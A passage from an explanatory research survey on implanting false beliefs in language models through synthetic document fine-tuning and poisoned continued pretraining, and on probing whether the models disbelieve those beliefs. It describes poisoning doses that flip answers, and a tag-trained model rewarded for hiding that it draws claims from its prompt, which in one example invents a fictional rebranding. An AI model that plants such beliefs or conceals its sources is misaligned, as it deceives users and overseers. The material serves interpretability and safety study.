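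where c is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in activation space, and each f is the strength of that direction in the activation at hand. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. A direction together with its strength is a "feature", and researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts in which its strength is high. The SAE in this experiment had more than 100,000 features. Its training data combined general text with a large collection of conversations between users and chatbots.

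The researchers trained a mass-mean probe, with direction θ, on all 60 domains. They computed the dot product θ·d between the probe and each feature's direction d, and inspected the 20 features with the largest positive or negative scores. A positive score means that the feature points towards the probe's "true" side, and a negative score towards its "false" side. They give example texts for six of the 20.

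| Feature | Texts in which it is active | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Wrong claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada | 3 | −0.36 |
| "Normal" | Statistical outliers and typical data; belonging to a social majority | 4 | +0.34 |
| Classification | Category labels, especially "true" and "false" | 5 | +0.33 |
| "Traditional" | Cautious or conventional choices, as opposed to adventurous ones | 6 | +0.31 |
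| Conspiracy theories | Claims that 9/11 was an inside job or that nuclear bombs don't exist | 8 | −0.29 |
| Hypotheticals | Hitting a baseball at 90% of the speed of light | 14 | −0.26 |

If θ and d both have length one, the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically score about 0.016 in absolute value, and even the highest of 100,000 random scores would probably stay below 0.1. The scores in the table are far above these random scores but far below 1, so the probe's direction is a mixture of many features.

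Two of the features are unsurprising. Any probe that separates true from false statements should align with a feature for false statements, which Slocum and colleagues call standard. The classification feature also makes sense, because the probe classifies statements as true or false.

The conspiracy feature fits some of the implanted claims very well, such as the claim that Western intelligence fabricated the Berlin Wall. Slocum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made such claims more like conspiracy theories, since they are untrue but now widely discussed in the model's training data.

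The hypothetical feature bears most directly on whether the model believes the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these claims somewhat as it represents hypothetical scenarios. A model could answer questions about inverse cube gravity correctly and consistently without treating the law as a fact, as people do when they reason about a "what if" question. But the feature is active on scenarios that defy physics, such as an elephant floating away under a helium balloon, and several of the implanted claims also defy physics, including one about honeybees breaking the sound barrier. The feature may therefore be responding to the subject matter. Running the same statements through the original model would help to settle this, because a feature that was just as active before fine-tuning can't be a sign of how the model stored the implanted claim.

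All six interpretations also rely on dot products, which can mislead. The SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A feature can score highly merely because it points in nearly the same direction as another feature that actually separates implanted truths from implanted falsehoods. Comparing each feature's average strength on the two would be more direct evidence.

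### Surprise words in the synthetic documents

The "normal" and "traditional" features led Slocum and colleagues to a flaw in their documents. They counted words that indicate surprise and found them much more often in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. The documents tend to present the implanted claim as unexpected but true. In the universe context for the Kansas claim, for example, turnout reaches "unexpected levels" in conservative counties.

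Because of this habit, the fine-tuned models often named the implanted claim when the researchers asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. The researchers think the adversarial probe relies on the same habit. If the model associates the implanted falsehoods with surprise, a feature for normality will help separate them from the truth, but this would not show that the model disbelieves them.

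Surprise words could get past the control. A language model writing 40,000 documents in which cakes bake at 450°F may call that figure surprising more often than it would a true claim. The documents about false claims would then differ in style from those about true claims, even though the same pipeline produced both. The published word counts don't establish this, because they compare synthetic documents with web text. Testing it would require comparing documents about implanted truths with documents about implanted falsehoods.

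This explanation would be fairly easy to test by generating the documents again without the surprise words and retraining. If the adversarial probes then missed more falsehoods, they had been partly detecting style. Slocum and colleagues already advise SDF users to make sure that the model writing the documents does not describe the claims as unexpected.

### Recency and other traces of fine-tuning

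The model also learned the implanted claims later than almost everything else it knows, and language models retain some information about when they learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets in sequence. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a meaningless string such as "sjdhf" so that the model could not use what it already knew about them. The researchers then asked the model a new kind of question about each string and saved the activations. They averaged the activations for each dataset and projected the six averages onto a plane, where they lay along a straight line in training order.

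A linear probe could tell the strings in the first dataset from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy when tested on strings it had not been trained on. Accuracy was about 85% with Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the adversarial-probe experiment, so the effect is not limited to very small models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested several simple explanations, such as differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence. When they matched the two groups on these measures, the probes did nearly as well at most token positions.

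Slocum and colleagues knew of this work and meant the implanted true claims to control for training order as well as synthetic style. The control is only partial, because the model may have seen a true claim in its original training before seeing it in the synthetic documents, whereas a false one would usually be new. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that traces of this kind of history can persist in a model. After the six stages, they trained the model for 30 more passes through all of the data in mixed order, so that every string was equally recent. A probe could still distinguish the first dataset from the last with about 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. An adversarial probe might therefore separate claims the model relearned from claims it learned for the first time.

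However, the pattern of detections doesn't look like an effect of recency. Events after the cutoff are entirely new to the model, so a probe that relied on recency should detect them easily. Yet these were the ones the probe missed, even in the rerun, where no implanted true claims prevented it from using recency.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves another kind of trace, which appears even when the model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of web text through models from before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the old activations from the new ones at each of the first five tokens, averaged the differences, and translated the result into words. For a small model trained on the cake documents, the words included "culinary" and the Korean word for "science".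 When they added the average difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues explain these traces as overfitting. Every document in the training data concerns the same subject, so the model can predict them better by always favouring that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models tested then predicted the synthetic documents worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten synthetic ones during training substantially weakened the traces, but in the Llama model it also weakened the implanted belief.

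Slocum and colleagues mixed no web text into the training data for the adversarial-probe experiment, so its model was more exposed to this kind of overfitting than the models in their other experiments. The training documents covered 40 subjects but were all synthetic, so any bias would have been towards their style rather than towards a single subject. A bias that shifts every statement equally can't help a probe, because the offset b cancels it. The bias could explain the detections only if it were stronger for implanted falsehoods than for implanted truths.

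A behavioural test shows that a model can single out an implanted claim without treating it as false. Slocum and colleagues told fine-tuned models that they had recently been trained on some false information and asked them to identify it. The models sometimes named the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the claim came up because fine-tuning had made it unusually prominent, regardless of whether the model treated it as true.

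### Disbelief or a remembered conflict

Style and recency concern how the model learned a claim. A probe might instead detect how the claim relates to the rest of what the model knows, most obviously whether the model disbelieves it. The assertion reflex hypothesis predicts that the activations should still represent 450°F as wrong, and that a probe trained on similar cases should find that signal. Slocum and colleagues adopt roughly this interpretation in their summary of the work, where they say that when a probe correctly identifies whether implanted claims are actually true, the model's representations "know" it too. In the paper, they are more careful and note that a probe can distinguish implanted claims from knowledge without the model necessarily disbelieving them.

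A model could also treat an implanted claim as true while its activations still record that many earlier texts contradicted it, much as a person who has learned that a popular belief is mistaken still knows that it is popular. Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake claim in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one answer, the model described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as the temperature. If its activations carry a trace of that conflict, an adversarial probe could use the trace to label the claim false, even though the model treats it as true.

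Disbelief and remembered conflict both predict that claims become easier to detect as they conflict more with prior knowledge, so the results by category don't distinguish between the two explanations. The subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, give some reason to prefer remembered conflict. The adversarial probes detected these falsehoods. Yet in the behavioural tests, a model implanted with such a claim usually maintained it when a second model argued against it, and failed to find the error when asked to criticise a text containing the claim. If the probes were detecting disbelief, we would expect the model to abandon the claim more often. The comparison is loose, because the behavioural tests used the 70-billion-parameter model with one implanted claim at a time.

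For egregious falsehoods, the probes detect the implanted claims, and the models often abandon them under scrutiny. Disbelief is a reasonable explanation for both results, at least in contexts that prompt the model to examine the claim.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by implanting a different set of truths. Language models have some misconceptions, and researchers could use SDF to implant the correct versions, which would be true but conflict with what the model had learned. If an adversarial probe classified these claims as false, it would be detecting conflict with earlier training. If it classified them as true, the case that the model disbelieves the implanted falsehoods would be stronger.

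### How much weight the misses can bear

The probes' failure to detect a claim is a null result from a small experiment. The probes missed three of the five before-cutoff events, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If there were five after-cutoff events and the probes detected none, the true detection rate could still be as high as 45%.

The design also finds only features that many implanted falsehoods share. The probe must learn its direction from other domains, so it would miss one that works for the Kansas claim alone, although Slocum and colleagues describe the design as a test of whether *any* direction separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. Even a feature common to all five before-cutoff falsehoods might be hard to find, because with one set aside the probe has only four examples of the kind, among 55 other domains that may pull its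 weights toward other features. Linear indiscriminability in this experiment therefore means only that the probe found no shared direction, which is a weaker result than the term suggests.

All the activations came from layer 15, a sensible choice given where truth directions for simple facts appear. But a sign of implantation might not be clearest at the same depth, and a feature that reflects training history might be stronger in later layers. In the 16-layer model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied, the training-order signal was strongest from layer 8 onwards.

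It is also unclear how the result would carry over to larger models. Slocum and colleagues justify using an 8-billion-parameter model on the grounds that implanted beliefs are about as deep, or deeper, in larger ones, but their evidence for this is behavioural. Marks and Tegmark found that larger models have a more unified truth direction, which could make implanted falsehoods easier for a probe to detect. But a larger model might also absorb the synthetic documents more thoroughly, leaving less for a probe to detect.

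Finally, the probes were linear, and another method may easily identify a claim that no flat boundary can separate. Suppose fine-tuning completely reverses the truth readings for cakes, so that 450°F reads as 1 and 350°F as 0, and both statements carry a trace that only implanted falsehoods leave, perhaps from surprise words. On a plot of the truth reading against the trace, the four kinds of statement then lie at the corners of a square.

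| Statement | Truth | Trace | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, left alone | 1 | 0 | true |
| False, left alone | 0 | 0 | false |
| 450°F | 1 | 1 | false |
| 350°F | 0 | 1 | true |

Diagonally opposite corners have the same label, so no straight line can separate true from false. A non-linear classifier could separate them with the simple rule of reversing the truth reading when the trace is present.

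Non-linear probes add very little to linear ones for ordinary falsehoods. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe on four datasets of truthful and false answers. Their scores differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 comparisons, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But those datasets contain no implanted claims, and the square arises only when fine-tuning reverses the truth readings of some statements but not others.

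## Probe readings before and after training on false text in smaller models

Slocum and colleagues applied their probes to implanted claims and to the true claims they were meant to replace. If fine-tuning changed the model's world model, it should also have shifted the probe readings of claims that follow loosely from the implanted one, and left the readings of claims on other subjects unchanged. The LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts* tests this by comparing readings from 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models before and after SDF. The post was not formally peer reviewed.

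The author implanted three claims, one per model copy, by training each copy once through a set of synthetic documents. There were 40,000 documents for the wrong instructions for baking cakes, 60,000 for the claim that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, and 80,000 for the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where in the world you are. The author used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them.

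For each implanted claim, the author compiled 20 related claims, their 20 opposites, and 20 control claims. A language model drafted them, and the author reviewed them and removed any that merely restated the implanted claim. The post doesn't describe a similar set for the implanted claim itself, so each reading for that claim may rest on a single sentence. The post also gives no reading for a reference claim such as "Cakes bake at 350°F".

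The truth probe was a mass-mean probe on the middle layer, trained on Marks and Tegmark's Spanish–English translations and their negations ("The word 'y' does not mean 'and'"). On the 8B model, it averaged 93.5% accuracy on other sets of simple statements.

### The dwarf planet and what follows from it

In the 8B model, the reading for the claim about the planet rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Readings for related claims, such as the one about new school curricula, fell on average from 0.68 to 0.62, though they should have risen a little. Readings for the opposites of those claims also fell, from 0.29 to 0.26. A claim and its opposite can't both become less likely, so these shifts don't look like inferences from a new belief. Readings for the control claims, such as the one about sloths, changed little.

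However, the dwarf planet claim is a poor test of implanting because the probe already classified it as true before the model had seen any synthetic documents. This may be because astronomers do occasionally discover dwarf planets. The other two claims started lower, as the table shows. The last column gives the change in the gap between related claims and their opposites, which should be positive if the model is drawing the right conclusions.

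| Implanted claim | Model | Claim itself | Related claims | Their opposites | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 | +0.33 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 | +0.03 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 | +0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 | +0.32 |
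| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 | +0.42 |

The probe reading for the implanted claim rose in all six models, but in the 8B model the reading for the cake claim reached only 0.47, still on the false side of the boundary. Readings for related claims about cakes hardly changed in that model. This is roughly what the assertion reflex hypothesis predicts, although the post does not include the model's answers to questions about cakes.

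The mathematics claim gave a very different result. In both models, probe readings rose for the related claims and fell for their opposites, and the shift was stronger in the 8B model than in the 3B model. This is the best evidence in the post that a false claim can spread to its consequences. However, the 80,000 documents describe a world where arithmetic varies from place to place, so they must mention many consequences. The author filtered out restatements of the implanted claim, but does not report checking whether the documents already stated the related claims. If they did, the models may have learned those claims directly rather than inferred them.

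The post concludes that the smaller model spreads a new belief more consistently and the larger one keeps it more specific. For related claims, that contrast depends mostly on the results for cakes. Neither model shows much effect for the dwarf planet, and the larger model shows a stronger effect for mathematics. The small shifts could also be noise. If the shifts of individual claims have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 20 claims has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09. Every mean shift for the dwarf planet's related claims and opposites falls within that margin.

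The readings are also not strictly probabilities. If they were, the readings for a claim and its opposite would add up to one, but before any fine-tuning the sums of the two groups' averages ranged from 0.87 to 1.23. The 3B model's probe classified the claim that mathematics depends on location as true (0.68) before training. The changes in the readings after training are therefore more informative than their absolute values.

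### When the control claims move as well

In the 3B model, the readings for the control claims also moved, though the post shows this only in a plot and does not list the figures. A belief about cakes has no bearing on sloths, so fine-tuning probably either shifted the model's activations in general or made the model more likely to treat any statement as true. Either effect could raise the readings for the related claims even if the model inferred nothing from the implanted one.

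In the 3B model trained on cakes, probe readings for the related claims rose by 0.27, while readings for their opposites fell by 0.06. A general upward drift alone would have raised both. Some of the movement therefore seems to follow what the claims mean, though some of it may be drift.

How much drift the readings contain depends on whether the researcher fits the probe once, on the original model, or after fine-tuning, as Slocum and colleagues did. The invented two-dimensional probe from earlier, with the score 3x + y − 9, can show the difference. Suppose that fine-tuning adds (1, 0) to every activation and moves the implanted claim by a further (2, 0). A fixed probe keeps its old boundary. A refitted probe finds the same direction, because the means of the true and the false training statements have moved together:

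(μ_true + c) − (μ_false + c) = μ_true − μ_false.

But the midpoint between the means has moved, so the refitted score is 3x + y − 12.

| Claim | Activation before and after | Score before | Fixed probe after | Refitted probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted | (1, 2) → (4, 2) | −4 | 5 | 2 |
| Control | (1, 3) → (2, 3) | −3 | 0 | −3 |

With the fixed probe, the model wrongly appears to have become unsure about the control claim. Refitting the probe removes the shift, which is what we want if the shift has nothing to do with truth, but it would also hide a real change. If fine-tuning had made a model more credulous about everything, the refitted boundary would move to the new midpoint and the readings would look normal. With either probe, the implanted claim's score rises by 6 more than the control claim's. Comparing the two kinds of claim is therefore safer than looking at one alone,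 though it works properly only on the scores before the sigmoid, which compresses changes near 0 and 1.

The main readings in the post appear to come from a fixed probe. The author also refitted the probe after fine-tuning and found that the new direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the old one. This suggests that the direction changed little, though it allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. Cosine similarity also can't detect the kind of shift in the example, where the direction doesn't change and the similarity is 1. The post does not give the refitted probe's readings for the related and control claims, which would be the most useful comparison.

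Adding context to a prompt can move a model's truth direction without any change to the weights. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured the vector between true and false statements with and without context in the prompt. Context generally made the vector longer, and context that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge changed the vector's geometry more than context that agreed with it. Training on documents is a different intervention, but this result suggests that one fixed probe may not suit every condition.

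### A weaker separation between true and false

As a kind of control, the author also tested 40 simple statements that were obviously true or false, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". In the original 8B model, the true statements averaged 0.90 and the false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After SDF, the gap was smaller in every case.

| Training data for the 8B model | True statements | False statements | Gap |
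|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cake documents | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet documents | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics documents | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Correct mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The post interprets this as damage to the model's general ability to track truth and warns that false information "doesn't stay contained". A loss of separation, which also appears between real and invented things after SDF, would mean that the model's judgement had become less clear, rather than that it had gained one new belief.

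The last row of the table is evidence against that reading. Training on correct mathematics problems shrank the gap by 0.13, more than training on the false cake documents did. The author suggests that the change of subject caused this, and it might also explain part of the synthetic documents' effect. The two datasets that caused no loss consist of dialogues, which differ from synthetic articles and recipes in format as well as truthfulness. Training on synthetic documents about *true* claims, like those Slocum and colleagues used in their adversarial-probe experiment, would have separated the effect of falsity from that of style. In the 8B model, larger sets of false documents, which ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 documents, also shrank the gap more, so the amount of training may matter more than which falsehood it contained.

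A uniform shift in scores could also produce much of this pattern. In the 8B model, readings fell for true statements and stayed close to zero for false ones. In the 3B model, readings rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18 for false statements and stayed above 0.9 for true ones. If every log-odds score in the 8B model dropped by 1.35, a reading of 0.90 would fall to 0.70 and a reading of 0.02 to about 0.005. The gap between them would shrink to roughly 0.70, even though every true statement would still score well above every false one. The author reports that the loss of separation persisted with a refitted probe, which is evidence against a uniform shift being the full explanation, but doesn't give the refitted figures.

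Finally, the post finds that the related claims with the most extreme readings moved the most, with low ones rising and high ones falling. The rank correlation between a claim's starting reading and its shift averaged −0.67 for related claims and −0.39 for opposites. Some of this could be chance, because a claim that happens to read unusually low the first time will tend to read higher the next. The control claims showed no such trend, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. The author concludes that a strong prior does not protect a belief. This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that claims the original model rated as improbable were harder to implant. The two results may be compatible, since Slocum and colleagues' finding is about the claims that the documents repeat and the post's is about related claims.

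### Measured doses of false text

SDF trains a model on a large amount of text that consistently asserts one falsehood. *Layer of Truth*, which first appeared in October 2025, varies the share of false text. It studies continued pretraining, in which developers keep a model up to date by training it on newer text with the original objective. The researchers wrote plausible falsehoods that contradict well-established general knowledge, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest land animal. They put these into texts in five styles, including news, forum posts and academic prose. They then trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mixtures in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text was false.

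A full run took about 11,600 steps of at most 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 12 million tokens in total. If the corpus covered only the 52 questions in the main analysis, each fact received at most about 230,000 tokens of false text, roughly a hundredth of what Slocum and colleagues used for one claim.

The most detailed figures are for the 3B model. Each is the raw score (logit) that the model gives the first token of the correct answer minus the score it gives the first token of the false one. A difference of +1 makes the correct token about 2.7 times as probable as the false one.

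| Share of false text | Mean preference for the correct answer after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | −1.5 |
| 90% | −4.5 |
| 100% | −7.3 |

The average preference therefore changed sign somewhere between the 10% and 50% doses. Preferences varied widely across questions, with a standard deviation of about 6 at the highest dose. If the spread was similar at 50%, the figure of −1.5 would be barely distinguishable from no preference. At the 10% dose, the model gave the false answer to 8% of questions, the correct one to 64%, and something else to the rest.

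These numbers are hard to reconcile with the abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 listing, which says that flips occur "with minimal poisoned exposure". The later abstract says, more cautiously, that doses of 50% to 100% flip more than 55% of answers from correct to false. An earlier text gave flip rates between 79% and 91% across model sizes. It also described models as becoming less ambiguous as the dose rose, whereas the later abstract says that ambiguity hardly changed. The larger models were not consistently more resistant, and the 3B model flipped least.

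When the 3B model was trained only on false text, most of the change came early. Its mean preference was +0.5 after 100 steps, −4.8 after 1,161 and −7.3 after 11,610. At the 50% dose, it was still only −0.6 halfway through the run. The baselines are not quite comparable, because the earliest checkpoints for the 10% and 50% doses come after more than 1,100 steps, when the model had already trained on a good deal of false text. All the baselines in this analysis were measured after this training had begun.

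The researchers also looked for thresholds in ten ways of asking what hockey players hit back and forth. The answer to the direct question flipped only at the 100% dose, while the answer to a fill-in-the-blank version flipped at 10%. But several of the supposed flips are doubtful, so thresholds for single formats don't tell us much. The supposedly flipped fill-in-the-blank answer describes a small, hard disc of vulcanised rubber, which is a puck, not the false answer, "ball". When asked whether the object was a puck, the model had already answered "no" before any training on false text.

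### Where in the network the preference changes

The NeurIPS abstract for *Layer of Truth* describes linear probes trained on activations before and after training, but doesn't specify whether the probe was refitted. The layer-by-layer figures in the later version come from a different tool, the *logit lens*. It takes a layer's activation at the last token of the question and passes it through the network's own output step, as if that layer were the last, to produce a score for each word in the vocabulary. The researchers subtract the false answer's score from the correct answer's at every layer.

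This tool is not trained, so there is no probe to refit. A general shift in the activations can still disturb it, and if training the model changes the output step, the tool changes too.

With the highest dose of false text, the 3B model's preference changed mostly near the end of its 36 layers, in layers 29 to 36 according to the later abstract. On the cheetah question, the model trained on false text still preferred "cheetah" at layer 24, switched to "tiger" around layer 28, and ended at −11.5. An early checkpoint of the same model ended at about +4.5.

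At face value, this pattern supports the assertion reflex hypothesis, under which the middle of the network still holds the right answer and training changed only the stage that turns it into words. The researchers interpret the pattern similarly, as the model retrieving a belief but failing to maintain it.

The averages over all 52 questions make this less convincing. At the early checkpoint, before the model's answers had flipped, the mean preference in the middle layers was also close to zero, peaking at only about +0.5. The lens could barely detect the correct answer there even then, so it could hardly have shown that the answer was later lost. The middle layers may represent the answer in a form that the output step can't yet use. Truth probes learn their direction directly from the middle layers, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments such probes often classified implanted claims as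 true there.

The first layers are even harder to interpret. For the cheetah question, the lens gave "cheetah" a lead of about 18 at layer 0, where the network has only looked up each token's vector. The last token's activation doesn't yet contain any information about the rest of the question, so the lead can't reflect knowledge about animals. The researchers found that patterns in the middle layers varied from question to question and that only the late drop was systematic.

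They also compared the activations of clean and poisoned checkpoints using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that is high when two networks arrange the same inputs in a similar pattern. Similarity fell in the earliest and last layers and stayed higher in between. The drop in the early layers was largest when all the training text was false. This is evidence against the idea that training changed only the layers near the output, but CKA does not show whether the changes concern truth or only the style of the new text. Like a refitted probe, CKA also ignores any shift that moves all activations equally. Finding where a network recalls a fine-tuned fact requires intervening on its layers.

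### Whether the change can be undone

The researchers tried one such intervention, copying activations from a clean checkpoint into the poisoned model while it answered. This partly restored the correct answers, with a best result of 56.8%. Marks and Tegmark used the same method, called patching, for their city statements. The result suggests that the later layers can still use correct information when they receive it. It doesn't show that the poisoned model retains that information, because the clean checkpoint supplies it.

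Training the poisoned model on clean text would be a more practical remedy, but *Layer of Truth* doesn't establish whether this reverses the change. The NeurIPS abstract lists reversibility with clean data among the study's measures, yet it describes methods of reversing the flips as unfinished work, and the later figures concern patching.

An older experiment suggests that removing an implanted falsehood through further training might take a long time. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* injected invented facts into language models and continued training. Facts that conflicted with common knowledge survived for tens of thousands of training steps, longer than random facts or facts consistent with what the model knew. The continued training did not aim to correct the invented facts, however, and text that directly contradicts a falsehood may remove it faster.

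### Damage from the training itself

*Layer of Truth* does not follow the readings of any control claims through the layers. The closest substitute is a set of general tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The original 3B model scored 0.53 on HellaSwag, while the models trained on false text averaged between 0.37 and 0.41 across checkpoints. The researchers attribute this drop to the false text.

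The paper's comparison run raises doubt about how much of the drop in probe score the false text caused. When the same model was trained on the same schedule without any false text, its score also fell, by 0.15 to 0.17 at the later checkpoints. The models trained on false text lost between 0.12 and 0.16 on average, and at most about 0.18. The false text seems to have made the decline start earlier, but there is little sign that it made the final loss larger. Much of the loss would then come from continued training on this kind of text, whether true or false.

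The models' explanations show a similar mixture of effects. The researchers gave each poisoned model a question with the model's own false answer and asked it to explain the answer. After 300 training steps, the 7B model explained that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus has four protons. The false belief may have spread to a related claim, but because the prompt included the false answer, a model not trained on false text might have given the same explanation. Much later in training, the 3B model still answered that Marseille is the capital of France, but when asked to explain, it wrote a traveller's post asking for tips on neighbourhoods and bouillabaisse instead of answering the question. By then it had picked up the style of its training texts as well as their content.

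Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The same measurements could well give different results on a 70-billion-parameter model, which has a more unified truth direction.

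## Reading words of doubt from the middle layers

The logit lens works poorly in the middle of a network because it decodes every layer as if that layer stored information in the form the output step uses. A newer tool, the *Jacobian lens*, first translates a middle-layer activation into that form and then decodes it into words. Sutradhar and Roger used it to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a model's activations just after it read an implanted claim or while it asserted one. If fine-tuning had taught the model only an assertion reflex, its older knowledge would still contradict the claim, and the contradiction might show up as words like these.

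### From an activation to a list of words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built the lens by asking how a slight change to an activation in a middle layer would change the activations in the final layer. For very small changes, a grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes this effect. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final layer changes with one number in the middle layer. A change at one token also affects the final layer at later tokens, so each pair of positions has its own matrix.

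A matrix from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever that word is doing in the prompt. To isolate the general disposition, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the matrices over a thousand prompts, over every token position t and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_middle(t).

Each layer has one such averaged matrix. To decode an activation h, a researcher computes

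lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h)).

Here W is the model's output matrix, which has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

A small example with invented numbers shows what J adds. Suppose an activation h has only two entries, and a middle layer stores doubt in the first while the output step reads it from the second. The output row for "cake" is (1, 0), the row for "false" is (0, 1), and h is (3, 1). The logit lens gives "cake" a score of 3 and "false" a score of 1. If J swaps the two entries, J·h is (1, 3), so "false" scores 3 and "cake" scores 1.

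The lens's score for a word is similar to what a truth probe computes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the score as the dot product of the activation with a direction for that word, divided by a scale that is the same for all words. The lens's directions come from the network's later layers, while a truth probe's direction comes from labelled statements. Because the lens doesn't need examples of falsehoods, it can't pick up an accidental feature of those examples. But it detects only what the model is disposed to put into words, and Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a model's features lie outside the part of the activation that the lens captures.

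They did find that the lens can reveal objections that a model never writes down. When they wrote the opening of a reply that went against the model's own preferences and had the model continue it, the word "BUT" appeared in the decoded lists. The lists are useful in the middle layers, because they are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network and become predictions of the next word in the last few layers. Even in the middle layers the lens is approximate, because it replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives conditions under which this map is close to the best possible linear readout, and describes how non-linear behaviour makes it deviate from that readout.

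### Counting falsity words

Sutradhar and Roger fitted a lens to Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They used 24 general texts of at most 128 tokens each, far fewer than the thousand prompts in the original work. At each token and layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words were on a list of falsity words. The average of these counts over tokens, claims and layers 16 to 28 is the *falsity readout*.

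For example, two tokens and two layers give four lists of ten words. If the lists contain 0, 1, 1 and 0 falsity words, the readout is 0.5. The readout can range from 0 to 10, but values near 1 are already high, because the lists contain many other words even when the model represents a statement as false.

The list has 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, plus their single-token variants. It includes Chinese words because the lens often decodes Qwen's activations into Chinese. Some entries, such as "confusing" and "misunderstanding", indicate difficulty understanding a text more than falsity.

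A fixed word list makes the readout easy to compute, but it can miss signs of doubt. A model might represent a claim as an urban legend, which takes more than one token and isn't on the list. The count also ignores "false" if it ranks eleventh, which could happen when an activation is full of words about baking. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how much the choice of words can matter in a related task, using the lens to predict whether a model would write a particular marker in its reply. A readout taken from earlier work had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one based on an extended word list reached 0.717.

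### One claim per model, or any claim in a tag

SDF requires separate training for each new claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would accept any claim placed in its prompt, and they used the falsity readout as one test of whether it did.

They had a language model write about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas, spread evenly over the same four plausibility categories that Slocum and colleagues used. They then trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 claims, with around 500 documents for most claims. A system prompt before each document stated its claim inside a "facts" tag. The model had to predict only the document, so it learned to continue as if the tag's contents were true. Some of the tagged claims were true, which kept the model from learning to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The training data for this *tag-trained model* also included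 ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant.

At test time, the researchers put a claim from outside the training data in the tag and used the model as a normal chatbot. One claim was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a question cited Apple's own account of its founding in California in 1976, a tag-trained version of OLMo-2-7B, another small model, invented a 2006 rebranding campaign to explain the discrepancy. On simple questions about new claims, the original Qwen model acted on the claim 9% of the time, compared with 86% for a model trained on 10,000 claims.

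Sutradhar and Roger compared four kinds of model:

- the original Qwen3-8B
- 25 single-claim models, each trained by ordinary SDF on 10,000 documents about one claim, without any tag
- the tag-trained model
- the tag-trained model after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards some outputs over others

The last stage was meant to stop the model from writing phrases like "the provided facts state that". A second language model read each answer, including the written reasoning. It gave a reward of 1 if the first model acted as though the claim were true and never named the tag or the system prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise.

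### Readings at the end of the tag

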